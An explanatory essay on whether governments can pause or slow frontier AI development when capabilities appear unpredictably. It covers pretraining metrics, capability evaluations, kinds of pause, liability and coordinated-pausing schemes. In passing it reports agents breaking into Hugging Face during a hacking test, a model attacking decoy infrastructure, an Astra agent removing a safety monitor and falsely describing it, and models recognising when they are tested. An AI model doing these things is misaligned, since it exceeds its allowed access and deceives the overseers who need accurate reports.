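# Whether regulation can pause or slow AI development when developers cannot foresee what their models will do

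## How a model is built, and when its abilities become known

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some of the companies themselves have argued about whether governments should pause or slow the work. A difficulty throughout this debate is that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as the news site PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

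*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists unforeseen capabilities among the reasons frontier models are hard to regulate, alongside the difficulty of preventing misuse and the speed at which models spread. It recommends that rules cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, not only models that do, because several of its proposed precautions would apply before anyone knows whether a model has them.

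Some people think a pause aimed at one dangerous line of development is impractical, since nobody can say beforehand which line is dangerous. Others would test each model and hold it back if the results show danger, or would limit something a developer knows before training starts, such as the amount of computing power. Which view is right depends a good deal on what a developer knows at each stage of building a model.

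The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into six stages, which often overlap: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because the company published several dated accounts of the weeks before the model's release in September 2026. OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

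### Pretraining, and the number developers watch

In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a vast body of text and other data to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each wrong prediction slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of material but has not yet been adapted for any use.

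Before the run starts, the developer knows how much computing power it will spend and what data it will use. During the run it can watch the model's average prediction error fall. The usual measure of that error is log-perplexity, also called loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given all the tokens before it).

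Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.1. The negative logarithms are about 0.105 and 2.303, and their average is 1.204. Turning that back into a probability (*e* to the power −1.204) gives 0.30, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1. This is well below the ordinary average of 0.5 because the measure gives heavy weight to confident mistakes.

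The same conversion works for real models. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for a recent model. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in the field, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a probability of about 37% on average (again the geometric mean), and the recent model about 47%. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the log-perplexity, so the two models have perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A model choosing at random among that many equally likely tokens would have the same perplexity.

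OpenAI took these measurements on its own internal code. A value of 0.76 on code is not comparable with 0.76 on novels, and the value also depends on how the software splits text into tokens, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The average does not correspond to any one task, so a developer can watch it fall for weeks without learning whether the model can write a working cyberattack.

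An intervention at this stage can prevent more than one at any later stage. No model exists if the training run never begins, and if the developer halts it halfway, the last saved version will be weaker than the planned model. The developer can also remove material from the data before training, and Bengio and colleagues mention filtering out dangerous knowledge as one use of data curation.

### Post-training and elicitation

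Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones, based on human preferences or, in fields like mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so this is the stage when they start to learn about the model in detail.

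How much of a model's final ability comes from this stage depends partly on how one describes it. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Pachocki sees the later techniques mostly as ways of drawing out abilities that models already have from pretraining. His example is GPT-4, which proved able to make good use of a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps written out before the answer. OpenAI then trained models specifically to do this, which produced the modern "reasoning" model. On either description, the full extent of the ability became known some time after the pretraining that made it possible.

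A developer can stop a single post-training run and leave the others going. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that in August 2026 it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller runs continued. After a halt at this stage, the base model remains on the developer's machines, and training can resume from it.

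A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a given thing, usually a dangerous one. The result, and how informative it is, depends on how hard the testers worked at elicitation, which means getting the most out of the model through better prompts, tools or further training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it during a test. Evaluators have to infer competence from the performance they observe.

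The tests on Astra show what this involves in practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help; or
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

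OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested the model's ability to attack software. Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that require building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it assembled a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it built a chain of attacks that broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the underlying computer.

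On 7 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until the account it published on 1 September. For more than three weeks, the company had a model whose most dangerous ability it suspected but had not confirmed.

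Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. The European think tank CFG, in *AI governance challenges part 1*, gives the example of a hundred tests designed to catch a model lying. A single lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but if it never lies, the testers know only how it behaved in those hundred situations.

### Internal use and release

A developer can use a finished or nearly finished model inside the company long before any customer sees it, a practice called internal deployment. The model writes code, runs experiments and may help build its successor, often with access to real tools and networks. During this stage, the developer begins to learn how the model behaves over long stretches of ordinary work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company added a "blocking" alignment evaluation before Astra's internal use, a test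 of the model's conduct that could keep staff from using it.

At this stage the developer can withdraw access to a tool or a network, or shut down one use at a time. On 7 August OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and a significant number were still paused on 18 August. A law that governs only release would not apply to these activities. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, describes regulation as totally misaimed if, for example, it restricts the deployment of language models but not their training.

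OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. People continue to discover what a model can do after its release. According to CFG, ChatGPT gained a million users within five days, and they tried things its engineers had not thought of. Two researchers found that a request to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" produced a definition of the word "distribute". The result was harmless, but nobody had tested the route to it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information emerges, which could happen when someone finds a new technique for enhancing a released model.

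A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still add filters, close accounts or withdraw the service, but it cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them for download.

The stages of successive models also overlap. On 28 August, six days before Astra's release, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. An order to stop work "before release" would have interrupted Astra at the end of its development and a later version midway through.

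### Four things a developer might foresee

The claim that developers cannot foresee what their models will do can mean several things, and it may be true of a developer in one sense but false in another.

A model's overall performance is the easiest thing to predict. Researchers have studied for years how loss falls as computing power and data grow, but predicting a specific ability from loss is a separate problem. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, note that the field has considered forecasts of performance on particular tasks unreliable, a view they dispute. Pachocki expects further "transformative" capabilities once log-perplexity falls to around 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be.

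A developer can expect an ability without knowing when it will arrive. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, already listed cybersecurity among the dangers to watch. In February 2026 the company released the first model that it treated as "High" in that field, one level below Critical. Although OpenAI had seen this kind of ability approaching, it learned only from a few days of testing in August that a model might have reached Critical.

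A model's behavior in use comes last. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. Capabilities and propensities can vary independently. In the experiments of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks because they differed in propensities such as risk aversion.

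In July, OpenAI agents working on a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted decoys around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests. Its successor, Astra, never did, although OpenAI found it considerably better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. Regulators would therefore stop Astra first if they judged models by capability, but Sol if they judged them by conduct.

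OpenAI ran these tests itself in a simulated setting, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A test in which a model behaves well is therefore weaker evidence about its conduct than a successful attack is about its capability. In October OpenAI said that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and given a false account of it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

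### Pauses and pacing

A group of people worried about AI debated pausing it in 2023 but could not agree on what "pause" meant, according to *Pause For Thought* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The proposals differ mainly in what would trigger the pause and how early in a model's life it would take effect.

A general pause halts all training or research beyond a stated level, regardless of what it might produce. It can take effect earliest, before pretraining begins, if the level is based on something the developer already knows, such as computing power. Participants in the 2023 debate suggested the amount used to train GPT-4. Other versions set the level by capability, which requires tests to show who has reached it. *AI breakout time* (2026), for example, describes a freeze at the existing frontier, which could either keep each company at its current level or let those behind catch up with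 the leader.

A conditional pause begins only when a stated test result or event occurs. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) describes a coordinated slowdown at the frontier that starts when developers cross agreed risk thresholds. Such a pause can start as soon as there is something to test, or after release, but too late to prevent the training that produced the ability. OpenAI's decision of 7 August was a conditional pause, though it was self-imposed and covered only part of the work. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar "surgical" pause, which would come just before AI becomes dangerous so that safety researchers have the most advanced models to study. The blog notes that people might not know when that moment has come.

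Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it entirely, so that safety work can keep up. A developer can do this at different points on the timeline by spreading out its training runs, its internal use of new models or its releases. In a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car. Some organizations use "pacing" for plans that include a pause. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of internal models, and what OpenAI called "pacing" in August included a two-week stop.

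A targeted pause stops one line of development thought to be dangerous and lets the rest continue. Whoever orders it has to know which ability is dangerous and which part of the work will produce it. In post-training, such a pause can be simple to specify. For example, it could ban reinforcement learning on hacking tasks while allowing training on medical questions. Pretraining is harder to restrict selectively, because the developer trains the model on all subjects together with a single objective. The developer can leave material out of the data or train the model less.

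## The argument that a targeted pause cannot work

A ban on reinforcement learning for hacking tasks would be short and clear. It might not keep models from learning to hack, since a model could pick up the skill from other training, and whoever writes the ban has to know beforehand that hacking is the ability to worry about. These two doubts support an argument that a targeted pause is impractical however strictly a government enforces it:

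1. A targeted pause needs a target that a regulator can describe before training starts, because its purpose is to prevent that training.
2. Developers find out which specific abilities a model has only after they have trained it.
3. A rule written before training is therefore a guess. If regulators wait until they know, the rule comes too late. If they ban everything that might produce the ability, it covers too much. If they pick one method or subject to ban, the choice is arbitrary.
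4. So a targeted pause cannot do its job.

The four-step argument is a reconstruction, since nobody prominent appears to have published it as a whole. Researchers, think tanks and opponents of a moratorium have each stated parts of it. Some of those who agree that models' abilities come as a surprise draw the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a legislature in 2024 had wanted to pause the development of AI that can break into well-defended software. It could have banned the ability itself, but a developer would not have known it was breaking the law until it tested the finished model, when the weights already existed. The legislature could have banned only training on security tasks. It could also have banned all training that might lead to the ability, but that would have covered training on ordinary programming and probably mathematics.

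That narrow ban would have missed at least one model. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which is strong at finding flaws in software, only to selected organizations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior, not from training on security-related tasks.

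### No separate path to close

The best support for this argument is the possibility that useful and dangerous abilities come out of the same training. If they do, there may be no separate dangerous line of development for a regulator to stop. Software shows why this is plausible. To find a flaw in a program, an attacker reads the code, guesses how it will behave in cases the programmer forgot, and tests those guesses. A programmer repairing the code does much the same. Training that rewards a model for good repairs will therefore tend to make it better at attacks too, even if no one intends it.

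The ability that made Mythos Preview dangerous also made it useful for defense. Anthropic therefore gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organizations so that they could find and patch flaws in their own code before a model like it became widely available.

Pretraining mixes abilities even more thoroughly. According to Inc. Russia's summary of Pachocki's figures, OpenAI's log-perplexity was 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began to show new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the score fell below 0.8. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki as writing that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". Compression here amounts to prediction, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. If Pachocki is right, a regulator who wanted to keep pretraining from producing the cybersecurity abilities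 would have had to give up the mathematical ones as well.

His evidence is a handful of models from one company, and he mentions an exception. Chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity. Some abilities therefore come from later training, which a regulator could restrict separately. But reasoning is such a general skill that a ban on training it would hardly target dangerous abilities in particular.

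Harms from narrow systems can be easier to foresee. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Here too, the same tool could find medicines or poisons, but the researchers had chosen toxicity as the goal and knew what they were looking for. Anderljung and colleagues leave such systems out of their definition of frontier AI. They think more targeted regulation may suit harms that a developer intends or could foresee, and that what the developer knew or intended makes liability easier to establish.

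The Mythos case is also weaker evidence against a targeted pause than it may seem. A model became good at hacking without security training, but such training might have made it even better, or produced the same skill a year earlier. A ban on security training could therefore delay or weaken the ability, though it could not guarantee that the ability never appears. A government that wanted that guarantee would have to stop much more than security training.

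### The unexpected capabilities problem

Anderljung and colleagues give the best-known statement of the claim that developers learn about abilities too late. They call this the "unexpected capabilities problem", meaning that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during a model's development and after its release. Prediction and detection are separate difficulties, since a developer might fail to predict an ability but find it in the first week of testing, or expect an ability and still miss it.

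On prediction, they observe that a specific ability can improve suddenly even while a model's overall performance improves smoothly. Their examples are unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi, and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how real these jumps are.

Detection is difficult because a general-purpose model might be good at more things than anyone can test for. What a model can do also changes after release, as customers fine-tune it on their own data and other people connect it to tools, build it into larger programs, or use another model to search for better prompts. In one study that Anderljung and colleagues cite, a model given a few examples and simple tools, such as a calculator and a search engine, performed much better than a model without help. They compare this to a carpenter, whose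 abilities depend partly on her tools. Even a complete account of a model's abilities at the end of training could be out of date a few months later.

All of this supports the second step of the argument, but Anderljung and colleagues conclude that governments should regulate more, and earlier. Rules for a few sensitive industries will miss a dangerous ability if it could turn up in any leading model. Developers also need safeguards before anyone can point to a specific danger if those safeguards have to cope with abilities that nobody has found. They recommend safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce compliance, which could include licenses for releasing a frontier model and potentially for developing one.

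Two of the stricter standards they suggest are assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. A regulator could require either without naming a dangerous ability. They do not go as far as proposing a pause, but they treat not knowing which ability to target as a reason for a broader rule.

The think tank CFG starts from the similar premise that nobody can safely infer from one model's abilities what the next, larger version will be able to do. It warns governments against relying on capability tests alone and suggests adding liability rules, controls on AI hardware and internationally supervised research facilities.

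### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty for technology in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example is the motor car. A British royal commission in the car's early years thought the most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

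Each half of the dilemma describes a way a targeted pause can fail. A government that acts early may target the wrong problem. If it waits, the technology may already have spread beyond its control, and AI models can spread quickly. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it let researchers apply for the weights. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Other models took longer to spread. Outside researchers needed about two years to reproduce and publish the equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

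Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he recommended decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong. He did not conclude that society should leave new technologies alone. His advice supports waiting for evidence of harm only while a later correction remains easy, and correction is no longer possible once a developer has published a model's weights.

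A developer can test a finished AI model for hacking skill before selling access to it, whereas nobody could test a prototype car for suburban sprawl. OpenAI was in that position with Astra in August 2026, when it had learned something about the danger and still controlled the weights. Acting at that stage is too late to prevent the training, and it helps only if the tests find the ability, but it gives a regulator an alternative to acting before the danger is known or after the technology has spread.

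### Who has argued this, and against what

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. John Villasenor replied in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (Brookings, 2023). Two of his objections concern what people can know in advance.

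Villasenor argues that a moratorium would delay all of AI's benefits. He expects AI to help with drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and education, and large systems to bring other benefits nobody can foresee. He also asks what size of system the moratorium would cover, how size would be measured and by whom, and whether anyone could write the rule without loopholes. It is also unclear to him whether the moratorium would extend to other research that could let developers get equally strong results from a smaller model or a shorter training run.

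His remaining objections would apply even if developers could predict everything:

- No federal or state body in the United States had clear legal authority to order a moratorium, and companies would challenge one in court at once, partly on free-speech grounds.
- The government would have to rely on companies to report their own compliance. Without a whistleblower, violations would be nearly impossible to detect, because data and computing power have countless legitimate uses, unlike uranium.
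- As the six months ran out, people would disagree about whether to extend the moratorium, lift it or replace it, and companies could not plan their hiring or research.
- The order would have no force abroad, so other countries would carry on and the United States would fall behind.

The argument about detection seems weaker for the largest models than for AI in general, because pretraining on that scale is hard to hide. As for unforeseen benefits, ignorance of what AI will do does not by itself favor either side, since anyone who counts unforeseen benefits against a moratorium should also count unforeseen harms in its favor. Villasenor could answer that the history of technology gives more reason to expect benefits. A supporter of the letter could answer that delayed benefits still arrive, whereas some harms are permanent. But delay can also cause permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting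 for a drug.

Villasenor was also arguing against a general pause. A targeted pause would delay fewer benefits but be harder to draft. Besides the single threshold that a general rule needs, it would need a boundary between the forbidden subject and everything close to it, which for hacking includes most of programming.

Other sources supply only single steps of the argument. In *Regulating AI*, an interview from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Bronwyn Howell says that no one knows in advance exactly what harms an innovation will cause. She explains that regulators who follow the precautionary principle respond by allowing the innovation only if someone can guarantee that it will do no harm, or only in prescribed ways that have already been tested. In their 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor expected improvements from inference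 scaling to be unpredictable and uneven across fields. Inference scaling means spending more computing power each time someone uses a model, so that it can "think" for longer. They also argued that industry leaders' forecasts deserve little trust, because these leaders know little more than other people and have a financial interest in the answer. They were writing about the speed of progress and drew no conclusion about pauses.

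People often reject a pause for reasons that don't depend on whether anyone can identify a dangerous line of work beforehand. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues from the history of nuclear weapons. Five recognized states had them when governments ratified the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and four more countries have acquired them since. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

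Amodei seems to consider narrow targets more feasible than broad ones. *The problem with slowing down AI*, a September 2026 Associated Press story published by The Times of Israel, reports how he ranked possible agreements between rival countries. He thought the most feasible was a ban on certain narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models by themselves, would be harder still.

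### Rules on uses, liability and known harms

Those who think nobody can pick the right target in advance tend to prefer rules based on how people use a model or on harm that has already happened.

A rule on uses might forbid anyone to make a weapon with an AI model, or require a hospital to check a diagnostic system before relying on it. The regulator can write such a rule without knowing everything the model can do, because the rule covers a situation the regulator already understands. According to Anderljung and colleagues, many existing and proposed AI regulations work this way and focus on high-risk settings such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They consider such rules valuable but incomplete, since criminals and hostile governments do not belong to any regulated sector and are unlikely to comply. Rules on uses may also miss what happens before release. OpenAI's agents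 broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no customer was using them.

Under a liability regime, a court makes the responsible company pay for harm after it occurs, so the government does not have to predict anything. The developer, which knows the most about its own model, gains a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. However, negligence claims in the United States and Britain generally depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, so a developer that could not have foreseen a model's ability has a possible defense. Strict liability removes this defense because the developer pays regardless of fault. Neither negligence nor strict liability works well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

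The third preference is to regulate particular harms once society knows the technology better. Developers release a model gradually, watch what goes wrong, add safeguards and withdraw the model if necessary. Villasenor similarly says that the United States should stay at the forefront of AI and use what it learns to identify and reduce the risks. There is evidence that developers do learn this way, since Anderljung and colleagues describe gradual release as a key way developers have found the limits of their models. Critics compare the approach to American drug law before 1938, when a manufacturer could sell a new medicine without first showing that it was safe. The approach works for harms that start small, are easy to see and can be reversed, but it offers little protection against an ability whose first serious use is a catastrophe.

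### Which kind of foresight the argument needs

To describe a target, a regulator needs to know what kind of ability is dangerous and what kind of work produces it, but not when the ability will appear or how strong it will be.

Developers have been fairly good at naming the kinds of dangerous capabilities models might develop, but they mostly don't know when those capabilities will appear or how strong they will be. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of sufficiently dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Cyberattacks had been on that list for three years when Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level.

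The claim that "developers learn abilities only afterwards" is largely true of when abilities appear, but developers can foresee most of the main categories of danger. A targeted pause is possible despite this uncertainty about timing, but a government that does not know which training run will produce a dangerous ability has to stop some runs that would have been harmless. People would disagree about whether that drawback is acceptable, which is a separate question from whether a targeted pause can work.

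The argument is sound for abilities that nobody has thought of, because no regulator can write a rule targeting them.

Whether a targeted pause can work on a known danger depends mainly on how far developers can separate the dangerous training from the rest, and less on how well they can forecast the result. Even if Anthropic had known years ahead exactly how good Mythos Preview would be at finding flaws, a targeted pause would still have required some part of the training that Anthropic could drop without also losing the coding and reasoning. With the system that searches for toxic molecules, a regulator could ban the search without knowing when it would succeed, because the search is a distinct activity.

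A regulator could also restrict an activity or a type of system instead of an ability. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement applies to an activity, and a company can tell whether it is using AI models to build their successors before it knows what the successors will do. Yoshua Bengio has suggested restrictions on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, though apparently without a definition clear enough to enforce. Unforeseen abilities do not defeat these proposals, but Villasenor's drafting problem applies to them, because ordinary programming assistants already act over many steps and help to build new models.

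Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a line of development is, from "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Weak risk evaluation makes it hard to restrain one line of work selectively, but a society might still be able to restrain AI development as a whole.

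For this reason, the conclusion applies only to targeted pauses unless further premises are added. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, developers stop certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, so nobody has to forecast the failure. A general pause does not name an ability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. *We're Not Ready* describes an ideal pause on any general enhancement of AI beyond the current state of the art, but is less sure whether a *partial* pause would be good.

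To rule out a conditional pause, an opponent would also have to argue that tests miss dangerous abilities, or that serious harm comes before the tests. Against a general pause, an opponent could add that its drawbacks are too great, that governments cannot enforce it, or that they could never safely end it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* makes the last of these arguments. It argues that the conditions for resuming are unlikely to be met within decades. Computing power would accumulate in the meantime, and if developers suddenly used all of it, capabilities would jump almost overnight. The jump would grow with the length of the pause, so society might keep extending the pause out of fear of ending it. These objections to a general pause may be correct, but they would be just as strong if developers could predict every ability. The argument about ending a pause even depends on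 prediction, since people would hesitate to resume only because they expected the jump.

Defenders of the impracticality argument can reply that foresight is still needed to decide what to test for. An ability that nobody looks for will not trigger a conditional pause, and CFG compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. A general pause can start without a forecast, but it still needs a justification. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* asks whether governments should halt progress over risks that nobody can quantify accurately. According to the essay, insurers rely on base rates, and the base rate for human extinction is zero.

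The reply about testing is sound for abilities that nobody has listed, but weaker for dangers that people have already named, such as hacking in Astra's case. The reply about justification requires more precision than governments usually have when they act, and a past without extinctions is weak evidence about machines that did not exist for most of it. The essay itself accepts that forecasts can be reasonable over twelve months, and even over five years, which is long enough to cover the next model a company plans to train. Still, supporters of a general pause must give some reason beyond uncertainty to expect harm large enough to outweigh the benefits they would delay.

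## The argument for testing first and stopping on the result

A regulator does not need to foresee what a model will be able to do if it can make the developer test the model and can hold the model back when the result is too dangerous. It still has to decide beforehand which kinds of danger to test for and which results would be too dangerous. In the case of Astra, which broke out of a hardened browser in the summer of 2026, someone had to decide that hacking was worth testing for, but nobody had to predict the breakout.

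Writers on AI policy call a rule of this kind an if-then commitment: if a model turns out to have a certain ability, then the developer must take certain steps. A hypothetical rule on hacking would have five parts:

- a threshold, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help;
- a test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold;
- a safeguard that the developer needs for any model above the threshold, such as security strong enough to keep criminals from stealing the weights;
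- a stop, which forbids the developer to use, release or further train the model while the safeguard is missing; and
- a condition for resuming, for example that outside experts have tried to steal the weights and failed.

The rule requires a developer to stop only if its model crosses the ability threshold and the safeguard is not in place. A developer with the safeguard can continue even with a model well above the threshold. This gives developers a reason to prepare safeguards early, which a ban on the ability would not do.

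Companies wrote the first such rules for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and dates the first policy to September 2023. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares these commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases and then improves. He concedes that they are often vague and thinly justified. But the research needed to make them precise and well justified could easily take decades, and he thinks rough rules that companies keep revising are the best hope of reducing most of the risk in time. He wants critics to focus less on rigor and more on how often a company revises its policy and whether it eventually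 answers the questions it left open.

### Extending the stop to other developers

An if-then commitment binds only the company that makes it. If that company stops, a competitor may produce the same ability a few months later without the safeguards. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a scheme in which one failed test would stop similar work at every participating company.

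The scheme begins with tests for dangerous capabilities on all frontier models. Alaga and Schuett want only very serious results to count as a failure, because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid passing a dangerous model. They do not specify the threshold for failure, and they call setting it one of the most difficult parts of the scheme.

When a model fails a test, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, stops training similar models, and deploys none of them. It restricts access to similar models that customers already use, which is possible only if it never published their weights. It also stops publishing related research, so that nobody else can use it to reproduce the ability. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that the research itself should stop.

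The other developers then learn of the failure from the company, a public announcement or an outside auditor, and stop the same activities on their own similar models. Meanwhile, the company isolates the failed model, for example by cutting it off from networks. It also investigates why the model failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.

Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could adjust the model until it just passed the test it had failed.

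Stopping the right models at other companies depends on how a "similar" model is defined. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria but leave the definition open. Someone would have to know which of these features produced the ability. That is close to the knowledge that everyone is assumed to lack when planning a targeted pause, but by this point a regulator would have a real model to study. It might still define similarity too broadly, and other companies would then lose time on harmless models until it corrected the mistake.

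The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, an outside body or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
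| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the most feasible version but also the least desirable. Under a pausing agreement, a company could break the contract and pay the penalty, and some lawyers and scholars worry that such an agreement between competitors would violate antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising, although companies might hesitate to give one organization so much power. If each company chose its own auditor, a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

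They also warn that the tests could be dangerous. Trying to bring out a model's harmful abilities is like gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test, so a regulator that requires tests also has to require a secure place to run them.

### Permission at each stage

Under coordinated pausing, a developer can continue until a model fails, whereas approval regulation requires a regulator's permission before the developer can continue. The regulator gives permission based on experiments that show the product is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a system for frontier AI, modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft.

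A company that plans to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power first applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, gives a timeline, estimates how the model's capabilities will develop during training, and lets the regulator verify the safety and security measures that it and the regulator have agreed on. During training, the regulator monitors the process and lists every requirement the model must meet before release, and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.

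After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets all the requirements, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states how the company may release the model and what safety and security measures it must maintain afterwards.

This system still involves some foresight, because the estimate of capabilities is a forecast, but the forecast does not have to be right. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, to find out how unpredictable and how manageable the training is. If the measurements differed greatly from the forecast, the regulator would have a warning before the run finished.

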